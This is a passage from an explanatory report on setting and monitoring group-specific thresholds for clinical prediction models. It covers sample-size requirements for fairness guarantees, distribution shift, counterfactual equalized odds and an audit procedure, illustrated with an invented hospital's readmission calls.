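Hardt and colleagues set sampling error aside because their method needs so few numbers. With two groups and a yes/no flag, it needs only the share of patients in each of the eight combinations of group, outcome and flag. They argued that past records give these shares very accurately when both groups and both outcomes are "reasonably well balanced". Medical data often don't meet that condition. At the invented hospital, the eight counts range from 720 commercial patients who were not flagged and did not return to 20 who were not flagged but did return. Groups defined by race, language or a rare type of coverage could have far smaller counts.

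### How many patients a rate needs

Only patients with the outcome count towards the true positive rate. If 2% of a group of 1,000 patients have the outcome, 20 patients count, the same number as in a group of 100 where 20% have it.

Suppose the model flags patients with the outcome at a true rate p. In a sample of n such patients, the observed rate varies around p by chance. If n is large, its distribution is close to the bell-shaped normal curve, and 95% of samples fall within this margin:

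margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

With 20 patients who have the outcome and a sensitivity of 0.75, the margin of error is 19 percentage points. If a hospital catches 15 of 20, its true sensitivity could therefore be anywhere from about 0.56 to 0.94. Reducing the margin to 5 points takes about 288 patients with the outcome. Parity depends on the difference between two groups' sensitivities, each with its own sampling error, so estimating that difference to within 5 points takes about 576 patients with the outcome in each group.

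| Patients with the outcome in each group | Margin for one group's rate | Margin for the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 points | 27 points |
| 100 | 8.5 points | 12 points |
| 288 | 5 points | 7 points |
| 576 | 3.5 points | 5 points |

At the commercial group's base rate of 10%, it takes about 5,760 discharges to get 576 returning patients. The invented hospital has only 100 returning commercial patients and 200 returning Medicaid patients. Its 25-point gap in true positive rates has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the gap is almost certainly real but could be anywhere from 15 to 35 points. The 5-point gap in false positive rates has a margin of error of less than 4 points, because those rates are calculated from the 1,700 patients who did not return.

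The normal approximation fails when counts are very small or rates are close to 0 or 1. If the model flags three of four patients, the formula gives 0.75 plus or minus 0.42, and the upper end is an impossible 1.17. If it flags five of five, the margin is zero, wrongly implying that the rate is known exactly. An exact interval, calculated from the binomial distribution instead of the normal curve, runs from 0.19 to 0.99 for three of four and from 0.48 to 1 for five of five.

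### Thresholds fitted to chance

A hospital that sets thresholds to equalise true positive rates, then measures parity on the same patients, will find parity whether or not it exists. Suppose a group has 20 returning patients and the hospital sets the threshold at the 15th highest of their scores, which gives a measured rate of 0.75. Because the threshold depends partly on chance variation in those 20 scores, the rate on future patients has a 95% range of 0.51 to 0.88. If the hospital sets another group's threshold from 20 patients in the same way, the measured gap between the groups will be zero, but the real gap will exceed 10 percentage points nearly half the time.

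*Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* pooled 100 studies with 44,503 participants. When researchers picked the best cut-off and estimated its accuracy from the same small sample, they overstated sensitivity, and the overstatement shrank as samples grew. The paper cites a review of 172 such studies, in which the median number of depression cases was about 20. In 76% of them, the "optimal" cut-off differed from a standard one, and 40% of those studies recommended using their own.

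Levis, Bhandari and colleagues point out in *Bias in diagnostic accuracy estimates due to data-driven cutoff selection* that researchers sometimes conclude from data-driven cut-offs that particular subgroups need different thresholds. A hospital that calculates a separate threshold for every small group will likewise find differences, even if one threshold would suit them all.

A hospital can expose the problem by setting thresholds on one set of patients and measuring the gap between groups on a held-out set. Li, Zou and Zhang (2022) ran this test in *FaiREE* on samples of 1,000 artificial records. They set FairBayes, an existing threshold method, to keep the gap in true positive rates to 0.08 or less. On new records the gap averaged 0.117, and in the worst 5% of repetitions it was at least 0.265. Equalized-odds post-processing, which aims for no gap, left an average gap of 0.061 and a gap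 of at least 0.146 in the worst 5%.

Holding back data for testing leaves fewer patients for setting thresholds, which is a particular problem for a small group. If the invented hospital splits its records in half, each half contains only about 50 returning commercial patients. Bootstrapping avoids a permanent split. The hospital draws a new sample of the same size from its records with replacement, so some patients appear more than once and about 37% do not appear. It recalculates the thresholds, tests them on the patients left out of that draw, and repeats the process thousands of times.

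The resulting thresholds can vary widely. *Beyond Modified Transudates*, a study of a laboratory test for a viral disease in cats, resampled its data 3,000 times. The best cut-off had a median of 6.30, but the middle 95% of values ran from 3.62 to 17.42. The area under the ROC curve stayed between 0.92 and 0.99, so a score can reliably rank patients well while its best cut-off remains uncertain. Bootstrapping can also miss uncertainty in very small groups. If the model flagged all five of a group's returning patients, it will flag all of them in every resample too.

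### What a guarantee costs in data

Woodworth and colleagues show why exact parity is the wrong target for a finite sample. If one group has two returning patients and another has three, the share of them that the model flags can be 0, ½ or 1 in the first group and 0, ⅓, ⅔ or 1 in the second. Without randomisation, the shares can match only if the model flags all the returning patients or none. Even exact parity on the sample would almost never carry over to future patients. A realistic guarantee allows a gap of up to α, and a probability δ that the gap is larger.

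They give a number of records that is always enough to tell a rule with equal error rates from one with a gap of at least α:

n × P > 16 × ln(32/δ) / α²

P is the share of patients in the rarest combination of group and outcome. For a 5-point gap and 95% confidence, that combination must contain about 41,000 patients. In the invented hospital it is the returning commercial patients, who are 5% of the total, so the hospital would need about 827,000 discharges. Under the normal approximation, the same test needs about 2,300 returning patients in each group if the true positive rate is near 0.75. The first requirement is larger mostly because its bound holds for any data and for both error rates at once. The dependence on P does not come from the bound itself, however, and Woodworth and colleagues take it as a reason to collect more data on minority groups.

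Their analysis also favours setting thresholds on fresh data. When an algorithm enforces parity during training, the gap in error rates between groups on new patients can grow with the complexity of the models it searches. Correcting a finished yes/no model requires setting only four probabilities, so the amount of data needed does not depend on how complex the model is, whether it is a simple bedside score or an elaborate neural network.

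FaiREE needs far fewer patients because it works from the ranking of scores. For each pair of candidate thresholds, it calculates the probability that the true gap exceeds α, discards pairs for which that probability is above δ, and picks the remaining pair with the fewest estimated errors. For equal opportunity, each group must have at least

ln(δ/2) / ln(1 − α)

patients with the outcome. For a 5-point gap and 95% confidence, that is 72. Equalized odds requires 86 in every combination of group and outcome. Demographic parity requires 72 patients per group whatever their outcome, so it is the easiest of the three to guarantee.

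With only 72 returning patients per group, though, the guarantee may be nearly useless. Suppose the hospital sets each group's threshold at the highest score among its 72 returning patients. Each threshold then has a 0.95⁷², or about 2.5%, chance of catching more than 5% of future returning patients. The hospital can therefore be 95% confident that the two groups' rates are within 5 points of each other, but only because the nurse misses nearly every returning patient in both groups. Thresholds that catch about three-quarters of returning patients again require roughly 576 returning patients per group.

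In the test with 1,000 artificial records, Li and colleagues' method kept the gap within the 0.08 limit in at least 95% of repetitions. Its accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 66.3% for FairBayes, whose average gap exceeded the limit.

A hospital may also want a firm cap on false alarms. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Neyman-Pearson and equal opportunity*, designed a method for lenders that limits one kind of error and the gap between groups in the other kind. For the nurse's calls, it would work like this:

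1. Train the score on half of the records and set the other half aside.
2. In the second half, rank the scores of patients who did not return. Find the lowest threshold in each group that keeps the false positive rate under the cap with the required probability.
3. Raise the thresholds from there until the gap in true positive rates is within its limit with the required probability.
4. Among the pairs that qualify, choose the one that misses the fewest returning patients.

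For a cap of 10% and 90% confidence, step 2 needs at least 29 non-returning patients per group, which most hospitals have. Step 3 is harder because it relies on a normal approximation whose error disappears only as the number of patients with the outcome grows. The parity guarantee is therefore weakest for groups with few such patients, which need it most. The method can also fail to find a qualifying pair, although this never happened in the paper's tests.

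In simulations, Fan and colleagues compared the method with a rule that weighted the errors to meet both limits on average. Over 1,000 repetitions per setting, that rule broke the parity limit 33% to 75% of the time, while their two versions of the method broke it about 5% of the time or less. But their versions missed more cases. With both limits at 10%, the better one missed 49%, compared with 40% for the weighted rule. Even if a rule meets the limits on average, the single set of thresholds a hospital uses may break them.

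Guarantees that hold for any data can be too loose to use. *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification* (2024) derives an allowance for sampling error that shrinks with the square root of the sample size. Its constants are so large that, for a rate with a weight of one, the allowance stays above 100 percentage points until the sample reaches about 35,000. The derivation is not optimized to give the smallest possible allowance.

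### Switching from intravenous to oral antibiotics

A hospital study shows what happens when a real group is too small. Bolton, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Personalising intravenous to oral antibiotic switch decision making*, trained neural networks to predict, for each day in intensive care, whether a patient could switch from a drip to oral antibiotics. Switching early removes a possible source of infection. The records did not show when a switch would have been safe, so the researchers used the doctors' decisions as the outcome. A false positive is therefore a day on which the model suggested oral treatment but the doctors continued the drip.

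The team evaluated the models on ten random splits of 4,347 stays at a Boston hospital. A group met their version of equalized odds if its true positive rate was no more than 0.10 below the overall rate and its false positive rate no more than 0.10 above. The simpler of two models, with five inputs, had overall rates of 0.80 and 0.25. By race, its rates were as follows, with the standard deviation across splits in brackets:

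| Group | Share of stays | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 68.1% | 0.79 (0.06) | 0.24 (0.03) |
| Black | 9.9% | 0.83 (0.07) | 0.27 (0.05) |
| Hispanic | 3.9% | 0.85 (0.12) | 0.25 (0.08) |
| Asian | 2.9% | 0.83 (0.12) | 0.24 (0.11) |
| Native American | 0.3% | 0.97 (0.07) | 0.43 (0.35) |

The false positive rate becomes less stable as the groups get smaller. The test data contained an average of 11 Native American patients, and their false positive rate was 0.43, with a standard deviation of 0.35. Their true positive rate looks more stable only because it is close to its maximum of 1. In the larger model, with 37 inputs, it was 1.00 with a standard deviation of 0.00, where the usual formula gives a margin of error of zero. The group passed the fairness test in that model with a false positive rate of 0.35, exactly at the limit. These standard deviations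 understate the uncertainty because all ten splits drew on the same patients.

Bolton and colleagues applied Fairlearn's threshold optimizer to the groups that had failed the fairness criterion. In the simpler model, patients aged around 90 met the criterion once the tool equalised true positive rates, but the false positive rate among patients aged around 20 rose from 0.29 to 0.61. An equalized-odds constraint brought Medicaid patients into line with the other insurance groups. No constraint worked for Native American patients.

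Before correction, the true positive rate for Medicaid patients was 0.69, just under the passing mark of 0.70, with a standard deviation of 0.17, so chance could have produced both the group's initial failure and its later success. For Native American patients, the researchers call for more data, real or synthetic. Real records would help, but synthetic ones generated from 11 patients cannot show how the model performs on other Native American patients.

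### Intersecting groups

Groups shrink quickly when a hospital combines attributes. If the invented hospital divided its 200 returning Medicaid patients by sex and five racial categories, the ten groups would average 20 patients each, with a margin of error of 19 points. Comparing the best and worst groups would be especially misleading, because even if the true rate were 0.75 in all ten, the highest and lowest observed rates would differ by about 30 points on average.

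Some evidence supports correcting for combinations of attributes when the data allow it. In *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions*, Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues (2025) studied models that predict which emergency patients will need a hospital bed. They used data from two emergency departments to compare corrections for separate attributes with corrections for combined groups. Correcting for combined groups reduced subgroup calibration error by a further 5.7% to 11.1% and false negative rates by a further 4.5%. These modest gains came from recalibrating scores or retraining models, not from separate thresholds. Setting a threshold for each combination would require enough patients with the outcome in every combined group.

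Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, tested how well a fairness audit copes with small groups. They generated artificial records of 12,000 patients for each of 16 diseases and measured the larger of the two error-rate gaps for 15 attributes and three combinations. The median group had 308 patients in the test data, and the smallest, Black patients without insurance, had 30. For each attribute they also calculated the smallest gap that a test would detect 80% of the time:

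| Attribute | Average gap | Patients with the outcome in the smallest group | Smallest detectable gap | Diseases with a significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race and insurance combined | 0.70 | 3 | 1.02 | Not tested |
| Insurance | 0.51 | 39 | 0.29 | 16 of 16 |
| Race | 0.27 | 9 | 0.60 | 11 of 16 |
| Food security | 0.19 | 123 | 0.16 | 16 of 16 |
| Age | 0.11 | 30 | 0.33 | 0 of 16 |
| Sex | 0.03 | 149 | 0.15 | 0 of 16 |

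The largest gap, for race and insurance combined, is based on about three patients with the outcome in the smallest group. The smallest detectable gap for that combination is 1.02, but a gap cannot exceed 1. The audit found no significant age gap for any disease, but it could not reliably have detected one below 0.33, so this result is not evidence that the model treats age groups equally. For 12 of the 15 single attributes, the observed gap was below the smallest detectable gap. By the same formula, the invented hospital can reliably detect a gap of about 18 points, which is less than the 25-point gap it found.

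Roy and colleagues also set group-specific thresholds by insurance type on one part of the data and tested them on another. The thresholds narrowed the gap in all 48 runs, from an average of 0.51 to 0.22. Sampling error probably explains some of the remaining gap, but the search for thresholds also had to preserve 96% of the original accuracy and did not always find the best solution. Recalibration within groups narrowed the gap in only 19 of the 48 runs. Because the records are artificial, these figures are weak evidence of the size of gaps in real hospitals, but small groups produce the same kind of sampling error in real records.

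### Options when a group is too small

Pooling similar groups is the simplest remedy. Pooling three groups of 20 returning patients each reduces the margin of error from 19 points to 11. But if the groups' true rates are 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90, the pooled rate of 0.75 doesn't show that the first group needs help. Pooling records of the same group from several hospitals avoids that problem, provided the hospitals record outcomes the same way and the model works similarly in each.

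A hospital can also move each group's threshold only part of the way from the shared one:

threshold = w × own threshold + (1 − w) × shared threshold, with w = n / (n + m)

Here n is the number of patients with the outcome in the group, and m is a constant that should be larger when the hospital expects groups to differ little. If the shared threshold is 0.20, the group's own records suggest 0.12, and m = 100, the group's threshold would be 0.187 with 20 returning patients and 0.147 with 200. This protects small groups from extreme thresholds, but it also leaves more of any real gap in place for them. It needs only one extra constant, which is an advantage over elaborate methods such as the one that performed poorly in Dang's comparison when the disadvantaged group was small.

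Minimum counts stop a hospital from acting on noise, and Roy and colleagues recommend setting them before the audit starts. However, staff may read a missing result as a sign that there is no problem. An audit should therefore list the groups it could not assess and give an uncertainty interval, or the smallest detectable gap, beside every figure.

Sometimes it is best not to change the threshold for a small group. Eleven patients are too few to set a separate threshold for stopping a drip, and having a clinician review each case is safer than using a threshold set by chance. If the intervention is inexpensive and harmless, everyone in the group can receive it. For example, a nurse can phone every patient in a group with only 40 discharges a year, so no threshold is needed.

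The invented hospital can make the first cut in its Medicaid threshold now and wait for more discharges before deciding on the second. The first cut raises the true positive rate to 0.75 and flags 160 more patients, of whom 25% returned. The 95% confidence interval is about 18% to 32%, all of it above the break-even risk of 16.7%. The second cut raises the true positive rate to 0.80 and flags another 58 patients, of whom 17.2% returned. Because there are so few patients, the interval is wider, about 8% to 27%, and includes the break-even risk.

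## What happens when patients, hospitals or care change

Data from more discharges will settle the question of the second cut only if later patients resemble earlier ones. A threshold is a fixed number calculated from past records, but a hospital's patients, record-keeping and treatments keep changing. Distribution shift means any difference between the data a team used to set its thresholds and the patients it applies them to.

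### How fixed thresholds respond to change

A change in group sizes is the least harmful kind of change. If Medicaid patients grew from half of the hospital's discharges to two-thirds, neither group's error rates would change, because each rate is calculated within one group. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) tested a related use of group-specific thresholds, in which a model gives a set of possible answers and the threshold controls how often the set includes the right one. When only the mix of groups changed, that frequency varied by at most 2.4 percentage points. The experiments did not test changes within a group, which are the ones that cause harm.

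The outcome can also become more or less common within a group. Suppose readmissions among Medicaid patients fall from 20% to 10%, but the distribution of scores stays the same both among patients who return and among those who don't. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, prove that fixed thresholds then keep the same true and false positive rates. Equalized odds and equal opportunity therefore still hold if they held before. Demographic parity usually does not, because a group's flag rate depends on the share of its patients who return.

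Equal error rates can outlast the reasons for choosing them, however. Under the equal-opportunity rule, the hospital had lowered the Medicaid threshold to catch 80% of returning patients:

| Per 1,000 Medicaid patients | 20% return | 10% return |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| False positive rate | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Calls | 448 | 404 |
| Share of called patients who return | 36% | 20% |
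| Weighted errors at the lowered threshold | 488 | 424 |
| Weighted errors at the original threshold | 570 | 360 |

With half as many readmissions, the original threshold is better than the lowered one. If the hospital still wants equal true positive rates, the lowest total is 659, with a rate of about 0.60 in both groups (assuming straight lines between the known points on the curves). Leaving the thresholds unchanged gives a total of 704. Staff who tracked only the gap between the groups would miss the difference because the gap would stay at zero.

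Patients' risks change too, even though their scores do not. If the old scores were calibrated, Bayes' rule gives the correction:

new odds = old odds × (odds of the new base rate / odds of the old base rate)

When the base rate among Medicaid patients falls from 20% to 10%, the odds fall from 1/4 to 1/9, so each patient's odds shrink to 4/9 of their old value. A patient whose risk used to be 30% now has a risk of 16%, just under the 16.7% needed to justify a call.

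The hospital can estimate the new base rate, p, before any outcomes arrive, by rearranging the earlier formula for a group's flag rate:

p = (flag rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the example, the Medicaid flag rate falls from 44.8% to 40.4%, which gives p = 0.044/0.44, or 10%. The estimate is rough because halving the readmissions moves the flag rate by only 4.4 points. With 1,000 discharges, sampling error alone would make the estimate vary from about 3% to 17%.

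Asiaee and Aryan tested their theory on artificial data. As the shift grew, the equalized-odds gap stayed near 0.03, while the gap in flag rates rose from almost zero to more than 0.2. They built each shift to satisfy their assumption, so the experiment confirms the algebra but does not show that real hospitals change in this way.

When the number of patients with a condition changes, a model's true positive rate often changes too, because the mix of cases shifts. Suppose a model catches 90% of severe cases and 60% of mild ones. When half the cases are severe, its true positive rate is 75%. If a neighbouring hospital opens a specialist unit that draws severe cases away, and only a fifth of the remaining cases are severe, the rate falls to 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 60%, or 66%, even though the model and threshold are the same. If this change affects one insurance group and not the other, two groups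 that had equal true positive rates will differ by nine percentage points.

If a billing campaign prompted doctors to write down more diagnoses for commercially insured patients, those patients' scores would rise even if their health hadn't changed. At a fixed threshold, the nurse would then catch more of those who return but also make more needless calls, so the group's true and false positive rates would both go up. New equipment can have a similar effect. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) found that a Google system recalled 10.9% of women scanned on a newer Hologic machine, compared with 6.3% of those scanned on the older one. Early in the coronavirus pandemic, a different mix of patients and symptoms raised one sepsis model's alerts by 43%, and the model was temporarily switched off.

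When patients, hospitals or care change, equalized odds still holds if the model's inputs have the same distribution as before among patients in the same group with the same outcome. A change in severity or coding breaks this condition.

### Another ward, another hospital

The most direct test of group-specific thresholds in a new setting comes from Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*. They used records from a Boston hospital to develop a model that predicts whether a patient's stay will exceed three days, based on the first 24 hours in intensive care. They developed it on 17,641 patients in general medical, surgical and trauma units, then tested it on 10,442 patients in the hospital's two cardiac units.

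They corrected the predictions for age with a method from *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Debiasing Trained Machine Learning Models* (Alabdulmohsin and Lucic, 2021). The method gives each group its own threshold and randomises decisions for scores close to it.

| Gap between age groups | General units | Cardiac units |
|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds, before correction | About 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Equalized odds, after correction | 0.00001 | 0.16 |
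| Accuracy, before correction | 7% | About 7% |
| Accuracy, after correction | 0.8% | 11.4% |

The correction almost eliminated the equalized-odds gap in the general units, where the team had fitted it, but tripled the gap in the cardiac units. This is likely because the original model performed worse for patients aged 45 to 64 than for other age groups in the general units, but better for them in the cardiac units. An adjustment in their favour would therefore have been wrong for cardiac patients.

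This result comes from one hospital and covers one attribute, and going from general to cardiac care is a large change. The damage may be smaller if a hospital keeps its thresholds on the same ward for another year, but it may be larger if the thresholds move to another hospital, which could differ in more ways than these units did.

Schrouff and colleagues also tested an uncorrected model that identifies skin conditions from photographs. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was 1.05 percentage points on 1,924 American cases and 12.86 points on 1,843 Colombian cases. The Colombian patients were older, had a different mix of conditions and, in at least one group the team examined, had more photographs per case. Correcting for only one of these differences would have left the others in place.

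The largest body of evidence comes from medical imaging, but it concerns training methods rather than thresholds. In *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained 3,456 models on one set of American chest X-rays and tested them on five others from several countries. The models covered four tasks (detecting an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs or a collapsed lung, and recognising a normal X-ray) and four patient groupings (age, race, sex, and sex combined with race). The team measured the gap between groups in the share of sick patients a model missed, which corresponds to equal opportunity.

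On the original data, training methods that removed demographic information from a model or rebalanced the groups could close large fairness gaps with little loss of accuracy. Accuracy also carried over well to the other datasets, but fairness did so only sometimes. For detecting fluid around the lungs, with patients grouped by age, the fairest models on the original data were also the fairest on the other datasets (a correlation of 0.98). For detecting a collapsed lung, with patients grouped by sex and race together, the fairest models on the original data tended to be less fair on the other datasets (−0.50). The correlation was negative in 5 of the 16 combinations of task and grouping, and weakly positive in another 3.

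An outdated threshold is unlikely to explain these failures, because Yang and colleagues chose a new common one for each dataset. One of their examples suggests instead that the new data were harder to classify for both sexes, but much harder for women. On its original data, a model that recognises normal X-rays wrongly cleared sick women and sick men about equally often, with a gap of −0.1 percentage points. On another hospital's data, that error became 3.9 points more common for women and 0.8 points more common for men, and the gap grew to 3.2 points.

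A small fairness gap in the vendor's report is therefore a poor guide for a hospital that must choose a model before it has any local data. Across 42 external tests, the team got smaller gaps by picking the model whose internal features encoded the least information about patients' demographics. This method is hard to combine with group-specific thresholds, which can equalise error rates on the original data however much demographic information the model encodes. A hospital with even a modest set of local outcomes would do better to measure its own gap.

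### The same hospital in later years

As of 2026, few studies have tested group-specific thresholds on later patients or at other hospitals. Rodolfa and colleagues ran a similar test in public programmes and found that thresholds set on one period still reduced disparities in the next. Most newer work is related but does not test this directly. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) ran Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer in eight fields, including healthcare, and found that its effect varied by field and by model, which supports testing it locally. *Dynamic Prediction of Emergency Department Admissions Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence* evaluated a model by age and sex on 77,481 later patients, but used the same threshold for everyone.

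The best evidence on how gaps between groups change over time also uses the same thresholds for all groups. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) looked for fairness drift, in which a model's performance changes more for one group than for another. They studied 1.74 million operations at US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals, training models on data from 2013 to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They then measured performance every quarter from 2014 to 2023, comparing Black with White patients and women with men.

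The pneumonia model's false positive rate rose for both Black and White patients, but more for Black patients. For all three outcomes, the gap in false positive rates between women and men widened. Some gaps stayed the same while the model got worse for everyone, as with the gap between racial groups in the readmission model. Others narrowed because the model got worse for one group, as when the pneumonia model's calibration deteriorated among men until it was closer to that of women.

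Davis and colleagues also tested the usual remedy of recalibrating the model for the whole population whenever its predicted risks drift too far from observed outcomes. They recalibrated the readmission model six times, the pneumonia model four times and the mortality model twice. This returned the readmission model's gap in false positive rates between the sexes to about its original size and partly closed the same gap in the mortality model. It did not narrow the pneumonia model's gap between the sexes or close its racial gap.

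Recalibration also lowered the readmission model's true positive rate below its starting value of 0.69, although the rate rose in the version that wasn't recalibrated. Readmissions had fallen from 9.3% of operations in 2013 to 7.3% in 2023. Lowering the scores to match while keeping the threshold at 8.8% would flag fewer patients, which probably explains the lower true positive rate.

A hospital with group-specific thresholds faces the same problem whenever its vendor updates the model. Suppose a new version stops underestimating risk for the invented hospital's Medicaid patients. If staff keep the old Medicaid threshold of 0.12, which compensated for that underestimate, the nurse will start calling patients at an actual risk of 12% instead of 16.7%. Staff should therefore recalculate the thresholds for each new version.

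The breast-screening system's old thresholds soon proved too low for new mammograms. Kelly and colleagues set the thresholds on mammograms from 2016 and used them in 2023 at two London services, with separate thresholds for each service but not for groups of women. The system ran silently, so its decisions did not affect care. It recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, two to three times the rate of the first human reader. The team raised the thresholds after about two weeks, which lowered the rates to 6.7% and 10%. The area under the ROC curve was 0.98 on both the old and the new mammograms, so the system still ranked women well and only the thresholds were wrong.

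### When treatment changes the records

A successful programme changes the outcomes that staff later use to check it, even if patients and records stay the same. Suppose the counts used so far describe what would happen if the nurse phoned nobody. Under the equal-opportunity rule, she phones 80% of the patients in each group who would otherwise be readmitted. Her calls prevent half of those readmissions among commercial patients but only a quarter among Medicaid patients, perhaps because Medicaid patients have more trouble getting follow-up appointments.

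| | Commercial | Medicaid |
|---|---|---|
| Would return without a call | 100 | 200 |
| Of these, called | 80 | 160 |
| Called and still return | 40 | 120 |
| Not called and return | 20 | 40 |
| True positive rate in the new records | 40/60 = 0.67 | 120/160 = 0.75 |

The rule still reaches 80% of each group, but in the new records it appears to miss more commercial patients. A hospital that reset its thresholds from these records would start phoning more commercial patients, even though the actual problem is that the calls do too little for Medicaid patients. The rule's recorded true positive rate falls as the calls prevent more readmissions, and it would be zero if they prevented every readmission among the patients called.

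Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments*, respond by changing the outcome in the definition. They write Y⁰ for what would happen to a person without the intervention. Counterfactual equalized odds asks for

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y⁰ = y, A = a) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y⁰ = y, A = b), for y = 0 and y = 1

At the invented hospital, equalized odds means flagging the same share of patients in every group, both among those who would return if nobody called them and among those who would not.

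They illustrate the difference with a school district that assigns tutors. In the minority group, 40% of students would fail without a tutor, and 60% of those students already have one. In the majority group, the figures are 20% and 40%. A model flags 80% of the students recorded as failing and 10% of those recorded as passing in both groups, so it satisfies ordinary equalized odds. If tutoring works for half of the students who would otherwise fail, the model flags 59% of the minority students who need a tutor, compared with 66% of the majority students who do. A district that followed the model would tutor slightly fewer of the minority students in need than it did before.

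The difficulty is that Y⁰ is visible only for people who did not get the intervention. The method fills the gap with two models fitted to past records. One predicts the outcome without the intervention, μ, and the other predicts the probability of getting the intervention, π. Each person then gets a value

φ = μ + (Y − μ) / (1 − π) if untreated, and φ = μ if treated

Suppose patients have a 30% predicted chance of returning without a call and a 75% chance of getting one. Those who get a call count as 0.30. Only one in four goes uncalled, so for those patients the difference between the actual outcome (1 for a return, 0 otherwise) and the predicted 0.30 is multiplied by four. An uncalled patient who returns counts as 0.30 + 4 × 0.70 = 3.1, and one who stays well counts as 0.30 − 4 × 0.30 = −0.9. These values make no sense for an individual, but they average 0.30 if 30% of the uncalled patients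 return. In large samples, the averages are also right if at least one of the two models, for returns without a call or for who gets called, is correct.

The group averages of φ give the counterfactual error rates. The method then solves the same kind of linear program as Hardt and colleagues, with four probabilities as variables and a permitted gap for each error rate.

The method assumes that one person's treatment does not affect another's outcome, that the records contain everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome, and that every kind of patient had some chance of going untreated. Fixed thresholds violate the last assumption, because if the nurse phones everyone above the threshold, there is no data on what happens to those patients without a call. Randomised decisions have faults, but they do provide this data. The equalized-odds rule computed earlier, for example,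 randomly leaves one in ten commercial patients above the threshold without a call.

A hospital with fixed thresholds could use records from before the programme began, as long as little else has changed since. It could also withhold calls from a random 5% of flagged patients. Under the equal-opportunity rule, that would be about 35 of 708 patients, and if calls work as well as assumed here, about four of them would have a readmission that a call would have prevented. When the nurse has too little time to phone everyone, the hospital could get the same information without extra harm to patients by allocating the available calls by lottery.

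Mishler and colleagues tried the method on COMPAS scores for 5,278 defendants, treating detention as the intervention and allowing gaps of five percentage points. Before the correction, the estimated false positive rates were 43% for black defendants and 24% for white defendants. Afterwards, the rates were 39% and 42%, respectively. The gap closed mostly because the rule relabelled 23% of low-risk white defendants as high-risk, another case of levelling down. They presented the result as an illustration because they could not tell whether the few recorded characteristics were enough to satisfy the method's assumptions.

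The method had a different weakness in their second test, on more than 30,000 calls to a child-welfare hotline. The original flags were already close to parity. When the team treated a miss as more than twice as bad as a false alarm, the best rule was to flag every call. The invented hospital treats a miss as five times as bad as a false alarm, so it would need to adapt the method to scores, which offer more choices than a yes/no flag.

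Counterfactual equalized odds also measures need rather than benefit. It treats a patient who would return to the hospital with or without a nurse's call as one the model should flag, just like a patient whom a call would keep at home. To find out whether calls help Medicaid patients less, the hospital has to compare called and uncalled patients within each group.

### A monitoring procedure

Monitoring has to begin with measures that don't depend on outcomes, because outcomes can take a long time to arrive. A 30-day readmission is known a month after discharge, plus any delay in insurers' claims. Kelly and colleagues needed 39 months of follow-up to count the cancers that appeared between screenings or at the next one. The invented hospital could proceed as follows:

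1. Before using new thresholds, run them silently on current patients for several weeks. Compare each group's flag rate with the rate that past records predict.
2. Every week, check each group's flag rate, average score, missing inputs and unknown insurance status. Keep a dated log of changes to software, laboratory tests, coding rules and discharge policy.
3. Every quarter, once 30-day outcomes are complete, calculate each group's true and false positive rates, calibration near the threshold and net benefit. Pool several quarters where a group is small, because one quarter's figures will be mostly noise.
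4. Every year, and whenever the vendor changes the model, recalculate the thresholds on recent patients and test them on patients who played no part in setting them.
5. Throughout, record who actually got a call, and compare outcomes with those of similar patients who did not.

Staff should decide in advance how large a change requires action. *An AI-Assisted Tool to Predict Continuous Glucose Monitor Adherence in Children*, a study protocol from Oman, includes such a rule for the period before deployment. If miss rates differ between groups by more than ten percentage points, the team will set group-specific thresholds and evaluate the tool again. A hospital can write a similar rule for a tool already in use.

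A hospital that monitors the equalized-odds gap should tune its alarm on its own stable periods rather than copy another hospital's settings, and it should expect some false alarms. Roy and colleagues used artificial patient records to test a common type of alarm, which adds up small deviations in the gap until the total crosses a limit. Whether the alarm missed real shifts or went off without one depended far more on which random set of patients they had generated than on the disease, and a limit tuned on one set failed on others.

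An alarm shows that something has changed, and the right response depends on what it was.

| What staff see | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rates jump within days | New software, test, device or coding rule | Find the cause before moving any threshold |
| Error rates hold, but fewer flagged patients return | The outcome has become less common | Recalculate the best trade-off and reset |
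| One group's true positive rate falls | A different mix of patients, or poorer records for that group | Recalibrate or reset on that group's recent patients |
| Recorded true positive rates fall after calls begin | The calls are preventing readmissions | Check against uncalled patients before resetting |

Hospitals cannot always reset the thresholds, and there is no settled rule for when to stop using them. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* lists whether and when a change in fairness should pause a tool as a problem for researchers and policymakers to solve. A sensible minimum is to withdraw group-specific thresholds when they give any group a lower net benefit than the single threshold would, the difference is larger than chance explains, and staff cannot correct the thresholds promptly. The lowered Medicaid threshold meets that test once readmissions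 halve. The hospital should also withdraw group-specific thresholds if it can no longer record patients' groups reliably or learn their outcomes.

Choosing what replaces the group-specific thresholds matters as much as deciding to drop them. For the nurse's calls, the hospital can return to a single threshold for all patients the day it drops them. But if the score itself is faulty, for example because an input has failed, a single threshold would be no safer, and clinicians would have to choose whom to call without the model until the vendor repairs it.

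## Putting thresholds into service: reports from hospitals

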